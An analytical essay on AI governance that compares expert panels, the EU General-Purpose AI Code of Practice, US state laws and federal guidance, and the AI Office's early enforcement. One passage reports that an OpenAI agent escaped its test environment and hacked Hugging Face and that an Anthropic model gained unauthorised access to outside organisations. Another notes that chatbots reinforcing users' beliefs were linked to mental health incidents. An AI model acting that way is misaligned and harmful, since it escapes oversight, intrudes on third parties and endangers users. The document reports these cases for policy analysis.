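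An obligation has to go beyond describing a risk and specify what a company must do. The models of the imaginary companies Alder and Birch both broke into a simulated network on 36% of attempts. Experts using the IPCC's methods might conclude, with medium confidence, that a model with such a score is likely to increase serious cyberattacks on small firms. Alder and Birch could both accept that finding, and Alder would still withhold its model while Birch released it, because they disagree about how many more attacks are tolerable. More agreement among scientists would not settle that disagreement.

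Much of the IPCC's success at finding common ground therefore comes from not having to decide this. The Code's chairs didn't decide it either, but they had no separate body of governments to refer it to, so they left it to the companies.

The IPCC also had the advantage that researchers can relate floods, crop failures and melting ice to global temperature, which scientists measure in the same way everywhere. AI has no comparable measure, since training compute and test scores are only rough guides to danger. Researchers would have to agree on one before they could draw an AI version of the IPCC's "burning embers" diagrams, which show how risks increase with temperature.

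### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have set up two bodies that resemble the IPCC but give governments less control over the text. The older one, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, leads it. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. An IPCC assessment takes several years, and the United Nations University (2025) considers that AI needs faster reporting cycles, which traditional panels have not fully developed.

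*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says its more than 30 writers have "full discretion" over its content. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations provides "technical feedback only", so a government can argue against a sentence but can't block it. Governments do have some role in the work, since the UK's AI Security Institute supplies part of the secretariat.

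Civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, also review the draft. The writers take up comments "where appropriate". They don't appear to publish the comments or their replies, so outsiders can't do what Crippa and Bayer did for the IPCC and check whose comments succeed.

Under the original rules, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, the writers should seek consensus but also explain where and why experts disagree, and they can note dissenting views in the report. In the 2026 edition, they often put competing positions side by side. On jobs, for instance, they report that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect much lower employment and wages. They also present four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, from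 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Each section also lists gaps in the evidence.

This approach is an honest way to report that experts disagree, but it gives little help to someone drafting a rule, because a safety margin that is suitable if AI progress stagnates would be far too small if it accelerates.

Civil society groups had argued that the Code departed from the international report by making discrimination an optional risk. The report's 2026 edition has since narrowed its scope to risks "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities", dropping bias, privacy and environmental effects. This is close to the Code chairs' reasoning. But the report does not conclude that bias is harmless, and Bengio and colleagues expect other assessments to cover it.

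The report also uses "systemic risks" differently from the EU's AI Act, as it acknowledges in a note. In the report, the term covers the effects of widespread AI use across society, such as lost jobs and weaker human autonomy. The report classes cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. Its systemic category therefore includes none of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to treat as systemic.

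Even yearly editions may be too slow. According to the February 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the 20-hour attack on The Last Ones in some attempts. The two results measure different skills at different levels of reliability, but a threshold based on the February edition would have needed an update by the spring. Shorter updates now appear between editions, which makes new facts available sooner but doesn't shorten the time it takes to change a rule.

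### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, at most two of any nationality, whom the Secretary-General picked from more than 2,600 applicants. The UN requires them to disclose their interests. It also states that the panel won't set rules or standards, and that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The panel has even more freedom from governments than the IPCC's authors, whose summaries need government approval.

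That freedom has a drawback. Mach and colleagues argue that approval gives governments a sense of joint ownership of the IPCC's findings, and a government can't easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegates have approved. No government has that kind of stake in the UN AI panel's findings. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, therefore opposed the panel before it had published anything.

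The members held their first meeting in March 2026 and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio has helped lead the Code, the safety report and the panel, and at least four other chairs of the Code contributed to the 2026 safety report as writers, advisers or reviewers. Because of this overlap, agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

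In July, four months after that meeting, the members published their first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They conclude that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They describe evaluation methods as underdeveloped and the institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic", and note that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. These findings support the view that the Code's drafters lacked the science to set common thresholds. A full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

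The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. But the preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and members don't have to endorse every point, so readers don't know how many members doubted a given finding, or why. Much like the consensus De Pryck observed at the IPCC, this one covers the document as a whole, but there is no public record of comments and replies.

The panel covers more topics than the safety report, including human rights, the economy and children's safety. Its members report, for example, that chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, whether or not they are accurate, have been linked to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A signatory with a popular chatbot would have to consider this finding when it looks for systemic risks under the Code.

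## Who should write the technical rules?

The UN panel's members may assess the risks of AI but may not write rules about them. So far such rules have come from independent experts in the EU, officials at the US standards agency, legislators in California and New York, and companies dealing directly with the White House. These groups have different kinds of authority, and their texts are precise about different things.

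### How the EU came to appoint experts

EU lawmakers chose a code partly because they could not agree on detailed rules. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024) recalls that France, Germany and Italy feared that regulating general-purpose models would hold back European start-ups, while the European Parliament wanted a comprehensive legal framework. The two sides compromised by leaving the details to codes and standards. As a result, the chairs faced some political questions that elected politicians had not settled.

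The model for an independent chair was an earlier EU code, on disinformation. Critics thought companies had committed to too little in its first version, from 2018, and the Commission pressed the companies to accept an independent academic as chair of the revision. The AI Office nevertheless planned at first to draft the general-purpose code in private. It changed this plan after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

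In a draft published by the European Commission, the chairs mention gender and geographic diversity as a selection criterion, which the AI Office's call had not included. Six days before the opening plenary, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that three lawmakers were asking how the Commission was choosing the chairs. The Commission does not seem to have published its reasons for choosing these thirteen people over the other applicants.

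Governments then took more control over appointments to the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts that advises the AI Office on enforcing the Act. According to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025), member states insisted on at least one expert from each country and on reserving 80% of the seats for people from the EU and four neighbouring states, which leaves 12 seats for everyone else. Zenner doubts that every small country has a suitable specialist, and he credits much of the Code's adoption to the vice-chairs' practical expertise and long hours. Quotas may still make governments more willing to accept advice they dislike, as line-by-line approval does at the IPCC.

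### What the chairs could decide

The chairs' formal role was only to "synthesise" submissions, but they chose the frontier reading of systemic risk over objections from civil society groups and kept outside testing over objections from companies.

One of the chairs' drafting principles was that measures should be more stringent for "uncertain risks of severe harm". Others might reasonably have waited for better evidence before imposing costs on companies. EU law supports the principle by recognising a duty of precaution, but the chairs could not have shown by experiment that it was right.

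The drafters may have had less freedom over the list of systemic risks than the drafts suggest. In its call for participants, the European AI Office wrote that the working group would develop the list "based on a proposal by the AI Office". If the Office made such a proposal, its officials supplied at least the starting point for the first draft's six risks. No such proposal appears to be public.

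The Act was the chairs' main legal constraint. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that their third draft went beyond it, for instance by requiring external risk assessments. He warned that the Commission could not lawfully fix this by approving the text through an implementing act, because such an act may not amend or supplement a law. The Commission never adopted one, and lawmakers have since removed its power to do so. His objection still matters when the AI Office uses the Code as a benchmark for companies that never agreed to it.

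Ebers also wrote that the drafting went ahead without input from the European Parliament or oversight by member states. This is too strong, because the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes a meeting with the Parliament in December 2024 and several with the AI Board or its subgroup on general-purpose models. At those meetings, public authorities could object to the text but not vote on it. Ebers's argument about procedure is stronger, since a detailed EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, while the drafting of the Code rested on a single article of the Act that says little about method.

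The Commission's power to reject the finished Code was another limit. It reviewed one of the chairs' most contested choices, the absence of KPIs. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the Commission found this acceptable for now, given the early stage and the companies' varied capacities, but encouraged participants to consider developing KPIs later.

Providers could also refuse to sign, and the chairs acknowledged in the third draft that signatories would have to sign any update separately. Human rights groups that disliked a weak clause lacked this leverage because they would not be signing the code.

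### The closing statement

When the Code came out, the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter published a joint statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and wrote that it had involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Most of the statement concerns matters that they had no power to decide. Besides an update to the compute threshold, they wanted the Commission to:

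- review the chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years, and allow emergency updates only in very rare cases;
- set up a reporting channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and the same rights as national channels offer;
- expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster recruitment;
- create a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier;
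- work more closely with other governments.

The request about whistleblowers is revealing because, in the same chapter, the chairs had reduced whistleblower protection to an example of a healthy risk culture. They described existing legal protection as limited. Perhaps they had concluded that the law or the regulator should provide the remedy, a more innocent explanation than pressure from companies. But that would not explain why they removed the stronger commitment before anyone had filled the gap.

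A review every two years would give companies predictability but would be too slow for any rule tied to a test like the UK institute's cyber ranges.

### Should unelected specialists decide?

About 300 people joined each working group, according to MediaLaws, but only the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. It warns that the Code could become a "technocratic artefact" and mentions unease that some of the authors were neither EU citizens nor affiliated with EU institutions.

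The drafters' outlook probably matters more than their nationality. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* divides the civil society participants into three camps: people worried about catastrophic or existential risk from frontier models, traditional consumer and human rights groups, and copyright holders. The chairs ended up closest to the first camp on the definition of systemic risk. In a comment on the LessWrong post *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, someone from a safety organisation thought it would be easier to argue that AI safety was over-represented in the EU than under-represented, and noted that almost all the chairs were respected governance researchers. One comment is weak evidence, though the commenter supported the Code.

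Hugging Face had warned that the first draft's priorities would leave risks with stronger evidence under-resourced. Expertise helps to estimate how likely a model is to assist a bomb-maker and how many job applicants a biased model will harm, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a small chance of the first against the near certainty of the second. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) acknowledged the chairs' efforts but directed its objections, including one about child sexual abuse material, to Commissioner Virkkunen, who, unlike the chairs, holds a political office.

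The chairs differed from one another, however. Marietje Schaake had spent ten years as an elected member of the European Parliament. In the final text, the chairs moved some way back towards the rights groups' position on discrimination.

The best argument for having a few people write the rules is that clauses depend on one another. Suppose one group of participants wins a strict duty to use outside testers, while another wins a broad definition of the "similarly safe" models that are exempt from it. Each group has improved its own clause, but the exemption may now cover every model, leaving none that need outside testing. Somebody has to read the whole text and decide which clause to change.

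A vote among participants would not have been democratic either. According to CSIS, more than two thirds of those at the opening plenary were academics or individual experts and 21% came from industry, leaving at most about 12% for everyone else.

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, goes further and calls the "highly expert-driven process" key to the Code's success, because so few people understand risk management for frontier AI. Campos founded SaferAI, an organisation in the same small field. Kutterer was advising SaferAI when she and Zenner called for the AI Office to choose the chairs on merit. Such people are well placed to judge the chairs' competence, but less well placed to judge whether the public should accept the chairs' priorities. The need for an author doesn't justify secrecy either, since the chairs could have written every word themselves and still published a reply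 to each comment.

### Officials and the unfinished US guidance

Civil servants can also write the rules. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published AI 800-1, a draft set of voluntary best practices on the risk that people misuse powerful models to threaten public safety or national security. Officials revised the draft after receiving comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society.

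NIST published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) on 15 January 2025. It made the guidance more concrete by adding an appendix on methods of evaluating models and, according to the Federal Register notice (2025), two more that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks.

Commenters disagreed about thresholds and unproven methods, much as participants in the Code did. SIIA, a software trade association, wanted practices labelled "aspirational" where officials could not yet offer technical guidance for carrying them out. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the extra guidance for other companies in the supply chain but called for changes to the text on risk thresholds. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, reported that NIST had adopted many of its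 recommendations. Because the guidance is voluntary, officials could publish it without settling such disputes, and companies could ignore passages they disliked.

Having officials write the draft still meant relying on the small pool of experts. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the Code, also co-wrote with Schuett, Williams and colleagues *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of comments on NIST's first draft.

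The officials who prepared AI 800-1 answered to an elected government, which then changed. They were working under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft appeared. The comment period still ran until 15 March 2025, but no final version seems to have followed. The latest evidence of the draft's status is weak. An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the draft as still active in August 2025.

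### Legislators who wrote numbers

California and New York put figures directly into their statutes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. They considered training compute the most attractive cost-based way to decide which models to cover, but advised combining it with other metrics.

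Senator Scott Wiener then revised his new bill, SB 53, to reflect much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. It requires publication, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not independent audits, so the experts influenced the law without deciding its final content. Rishi Bommasani, one of their lead writers, was also a vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright.

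New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law:

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | As in California |
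| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same, with compute costs over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size for the main duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Report on a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | Replaced before taking effect | 1 January 2027 |

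SB 53 is therefore in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect within weeks. Both use a compute threshold ten times the EU's. According to Campos, the Code's chairs had publicly suggested raising the EU's threshold to the same level.

Legislators have the clearest right to decide how much harm society should tolerate, and voters can remove them. But the precise numbers they set can still leave companies much to decide. A company can easily tell whether its revenue exceeds the $500 million threshold in SB 53. The law's figure of 50 people defines which disasters the company's safety plan must address, but not how probable a disaster may be before the company must hold back a model. On that, the law refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk". The company still defines the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous and publishes its approach, much as under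 the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's standards for high-risk systems also leave providers considerable discretion.

As first passed, the RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The amendments removed that clause, which set no numerical threshold for the risk. Legislators found it easier to agree on which developers the law covered than on when a developer had to withhold a model.

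Statutory numbers are also slow to change. From 2027, California's technology department must every year recommend updates to the main definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

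According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor hired on time will not yet know exactly what to check.

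The accord has the backing of an elected president, which the Code's chairs could not offer, and the companies that agreed to it will have to carry it out. But it doesn't seem to have gone through any public consultation like the Code's. If the January standards turn out to be weak, outsiders will have no earlier drafts to compare them with, so they won't be able to tell whether companies softened them. Voters can hold the president accountable for the standards only if they can find out what the president decided.

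### Facts for experts, limits for politicians?

Rule-makers could copy the IPCC's division of labour by letting experts settle the facts while accountable bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. Aviation works roughly this way. According to AI Frontiers, the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, and engineers have to show that an aircraft meets that limit. Engineers know more than ministers about why wings break, but they have no special insight into how many crashes a society should accept.

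This is hard to apply to AI because, as CSIS points out, frontier AI lacks the measurable and widely accepted ideas of intolerable risk that industries such as aviation and energy have. A legislature could set a limit of one catastrophe per thousand years, but no evaluator could show that a model met it.

The division also fails where a single figure combines the facts and the limit, as the safety margin in Measure 4.1 does. The chairs required the margin to be "appropriate" but gave no size. In the chapter's recitals they invoked the precautionary principle, which favours a wider margin but does not determine how wide.

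Suppose that a company must withhold any model that can break into a test network on more than 30% of attempts. The measured score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, a fact that statisticians can supply. The company will sometimes be wrong, either by releasing a dangerous model or by withholding a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model's true rate is above 30%, R the cost of a wrong release and W the cost of wrongly withholding, the company should withhold the model when

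p × R > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + R).

If a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the company should withhold a model once p, the probability that releasing it is wrong, exceeds 1 in 20. With normally distributed errors, that requires a margin of about 5 points, so the company withholds any model that scores above 25%. If a wrong release is 999 times as bad, the limit on p is 1 in 1,000, the margin is about 9 points, and the cutoff score falls to 21%. The company would therefore release a model that scores 23% in the first case but withhold it in the second, on the same evidence.

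The division of labour works so far. Experts can report the standard error and calculate a margin for each of several ratios, and a minister or parliament can choose the ratio.

It breaks down when experts have to allow for what the tests missed. Suppose outsiders with better tools later raised four earlier models' scores by 2, 3, 4 and 20 points. The average increase is about 7 points, or 3 if the experts treat the fourth model as a fluke. Combined with the margin of 5 points, this puts the line at 18% if they count the fourth model and 22% if they don't, so a model that scores 20% passes only if they leave it out.

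Whether that model resembles the new one is a factual question, but four cases are too few to answer it. The experts must therefore decide how sure to be before discarding a warning, which depends on how bad it would be to discard it wrongly. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in general in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). The usual reply, that experts should report both averages and let somebody else choose, works for a single choice. But an evaluation involves dozens of such choices, including which attackers to imitate and when to stop testing, and no minister could review them all.

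Accountable bodies can still set the ratio and demand to see the choices that affect the result most. If a minister set the ratio at 19 to 1 but never heard about the fourth model, whoever calculated the average would have made the decision on a model that scored 20%. Under the Code, the company makes both kinds of decision and explains its margin to the AI Office in the model report.

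## What happens to imprecise obligations after signature?

When a signatory explains to the AI Office why its safety margin is "appropriate", somebody has to decide whether the explanation is good enough, and a series of such decisions gives the word its practical meaning. Since the Code came out, officials, a panel of scientists, invited specialists and the signatories themselves have begun to interpret such words. The number of people doing the writing hasn't shrunk much, because only nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter, but the number who can comment has fallen from about a thousand to those whom the AI Office invites or regulates. Most of the interpretations so far are stricter than a reluctant company would choose, but hardly any are binding.

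### Built-in rules of interpretation

The chairs used the chapter's recitals, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, to give later readers some direction. In them, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also accept that the commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act.

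The reference to guidance matters most because it lets the Office add content to a clause without reopening the text. The same recitals limit this by calling for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and simpler ways for small companies to comply. But a large company that defends a cheap test only because its competitors use the same one starts with a weak case.

### The first requests for information

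The AI Office could do little with these rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers of enforcement. It can now take increasingly severe steps:

1. It can request information. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine it for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for this: the company's information is insufficient, or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel.
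3. The Commission can demand that a company reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports.

The first requests went out on 24 August. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

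The regulator's questions show what it considers important, even though they set no standard. The Office asked about outside evaluators in its first round, after companies had fought the rules on them throughout the drafting. Once several companies have answered, the Office can also compare their answers and use the most generous arrangement as evidence of the state of the art.

The next requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's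 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. These questions were broader than the Code's reporting deadlines, which cover only serious incidents.

Bot Mutiny also mentions legal experts who dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. One possible ground is that the duties in Article 55 concern models on the EU market, and a model that escapes during a test may not be on that market yet. The voluntary Code may go further than the Act on this point. It commits signatories to assessing risks during development too, which would make this argument harder for them to use.

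### How much access is "appropriate"?

The outside evaluators' access is a good example of how much one adjective can leave open. The Code's definition of "appropriate" covers best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes that go beyond it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a level of access for each:

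| Level | What evaluators can do | Information about the model | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put questions to the model and read its output | Minimal | Best practice | Minor update, or low systemic risk |
| 2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jump in capability |
| 3 | See all internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step change, or a release that depends on the result |

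An evaluator with only the first level of access who finds no dangerous ability can't be very confident the model lacks one, because retraining might bring it out. Companies have reasons to resist giving more access, since an evaluator could leak secrets, and even word probabilities can help a rival work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with safeguards other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and reading rooms on the company's premises.

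They also report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code's example is twenty business days. But if the leading providers all accept a week, a company could call that best practice, and the looser reading would then come from industry habit without any lobbying.

The three levels are the researchers' proposal, and Tlaie works for Pour Demain, a think tank that has since campaigned for full enforcement of the Code. The AI Office is developing its own position through workshops. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the first workshop, on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, gave experts nine days in June to apply. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations or a record of influential writing on the subject, and the Lisbon non-profit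 with the thirty-day proposal would probably have had neither.

The second workshop, planned for January 2027, is about "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long they should stay, whether they should see incident records and models the company uses only internally, and what they may publish. The Office will combine the written proposals into one document, and selected participants can comment on it before they meet.

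If embedded evaluation becomes the state of the art, a signatory might have to host evaluators for months, even though the only figure in the clause is twenty days. The non-profit would then get more than it asked for, as a result of a meeting it couldn't attend. For now, the workshops only collect opinions, and a company can reply that embedded evaluation isn't yet the state of the art because hardly anybody has tried it.

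### Commitment 8 as a checklist

The Commission has gone furthest in clarifying Commitment 8, one of the chapter's ten, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code, it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. According to its abstract, the report concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarification is greatest. That measure requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work.

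The report combines three methods of legal interpretation, which examine the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers how other safety-critical industries organise these roles, then turns the results into priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

An invented case shows how such a method can make a clause more exact. To meet Measure 8.1, a company can, among other things, give the monitoring role to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. Alder, the imaginary company with the cautious risk tier, appoints a chief risk officer who runs neither, but the head of research decides her bonus and can dismiss her.

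- *Ordinary meaning:* Alder complies, because two different people hold the two jobs.
- *Surrounding text:* this is doubtful, because Measure 8.3 requires a balanced approach to risk from the people responsible for it.
- *Purpose:* Alder probably fails, because she can hardly check the work of somebody who controls her pay.

A drafter could turn the third answer into a checklist item: "Can anyone who runs research or product development dismiss the person who monitors risk, or set that person's pay?" An inspector could answer it in an afternoon by reading two contracts. The question is more precise than the clause and stricter than its literal wording.

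The report considers two general principles of EU law that can support opposite answers. *Effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect, favours the stricter answer. Proportionality may favour a lenient one if Alder has only thirty employees and no room for separate chains of command.

The checklist is advisory, so a company that departs from it doesn't automatically break the Code, but it would have to explain why its own reading is better than one the Commission has published. The report gives less attention to Measure 8.3, although that measure's optional examples, including whistleblower protection, would benefit from a checklist at least as much.

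### The signatories' own forum

Signatories also discuss what the Code means in a Signatory Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission, its purpose is to make companies apply the text coherently. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July 2026 meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses. A company with such a clause in its safety framework reserves the right to go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. Alder would be using such a clause if it raised its limit to match Birch's.

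The AI Office told the signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This limits what companies might otherwise have allowed themselves, although "exceptional" and "appropriate" will need interpreting too. The forum could also produce looser interpretations, because the companies that meet the regulator there all benefit if less is expected of them.

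Civil society is represented on another body, the Advisory Forum, which advises on the AI Act more generally. In November its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). CDT had objected when the Code's chairs made discrimination an optional risk. The Forum is considering advising on AI companions, the products at issue in the mental health example.

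### What companies say they do

Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Companies that need a starting point can use *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the evaluation group METR wrote from the perspective of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code. A shared template makes frameworks easier to compare, but it may also lead companies to copy suitable wording before they have the practices to go with it.

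*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, from the University of Oxford, matched an earlier draft of the Code with companies' existing documents. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that much of the Code described things companies already said they did. The paper explicitly makes no judgement about legal compliance. A company's promise of "rigorous testing before release" would match a measure on evaluation whether the testing took a day or a month.

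Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA addressed that weakness in an open letter to EU leaders in late 2026, with support from two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

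### Is the AI Office too slow or too small?

The letter's signatories also want the AI Office to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Code's chairs had complained about staffing before the letter. They asked for a much larger safety unit and pointed out that the UK's institute had recruited leading specialists from AI companies although it had no regulation to enforce.

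The Commission has responded that enforcement is real. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. Virkkunen said some providers received no request in August because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Mätzler, who represents providers, found the Office very cooperative before August and now sees higher expectations. He also reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which the chairs had wanted.

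These replies concern the Office's will and tools more than its staffing. The Office acted fairly quickly, sending its first requests within about three weeks of gaining its powers. Four months in, no fine or formal evaluation of a model appears to be public, though it would be early for either. Nobody will know how firmly the Office will defend its own reading of a clause until it rejects a company's reading.

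### Changing the text itself

The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about mid-2027. New technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could prompt an earlier update, and the Office may propose a streamlined procedure for it. No revision appears to have begun.

After the Code is revised, signatories decide whether to sign the new version. The Office could therefore lose some signatures by making the text stricter, whereas guidance takes effect without new signatures. This gives officials a good reason to tighten the Code through workshops, reports and meetings instead of changing its wording. Doing so is quicker and probably better suited to tests that are out of date within months, but it gives outsiders no draft to comment on.

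### The Disinformation Code

Something similar happened over a longer period with the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Online platforms and advertising associations wrote the first text in 2018, and Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first to sign. They promised, for example, to invest in ways of giving priority to authoritative information "where appropriate". The board set up to review the draft, made up of media organisations, fact-checkers and academics, complained that it had "no measurable objectives or KPIs".

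The companies filled in what the code left unspecified by choosing what to put in their reports. The Commission's 2020 review found that platforms applied the code inconsistently and that there were no common definitions or indicators. Nobody else was in a position to interpret the code's wording, so it stayed about as loose as the companies wanted.

The 2022 rewrite was much more detailed, with 44 commitments and 128 measures. Most measures required signatories to answer questions in writing and report figures, often for each member state. A permanent task force chaired by the Commission could adjust the indicators. Unlike the AI Code's Signatory Taskforce, it included fact-checkers and civil society groups, because they had also signed.

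The indicators produced a great deal of data, but much of it was unusable. *But Did They Really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) found that the large platforms' reports only partly met the requirements. Even a complete figure can be hard to interpret. If a platform removes 40,000 misleading posts in Portugal in one half-year and 20,000 in the next, there may have been less disinformation, or the platform may have searched for it less. To tell which, one would need an estimate of how many such posts there were in total.

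A 2023 pilot study by TrustLab, an outside company, came closer to a usable measure. TrustLab searched for the same topics on six platforms in Spain, Poland and Slovakia and compared how much of the content it found was false or misleading. Twitter had the highest share. The result depended on the search terms, but readers could compare the platforms because TrustLab applied one method to all of them. The platforms' own reports rarely allowed such comparisons.

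The code gained legal weight on 1 July 2025, when it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Signing remains voluntary, but the largest platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit that covers their commitments, and regulators can use the code as a benchmark for how well those platforms reduce the risk of disinformation.

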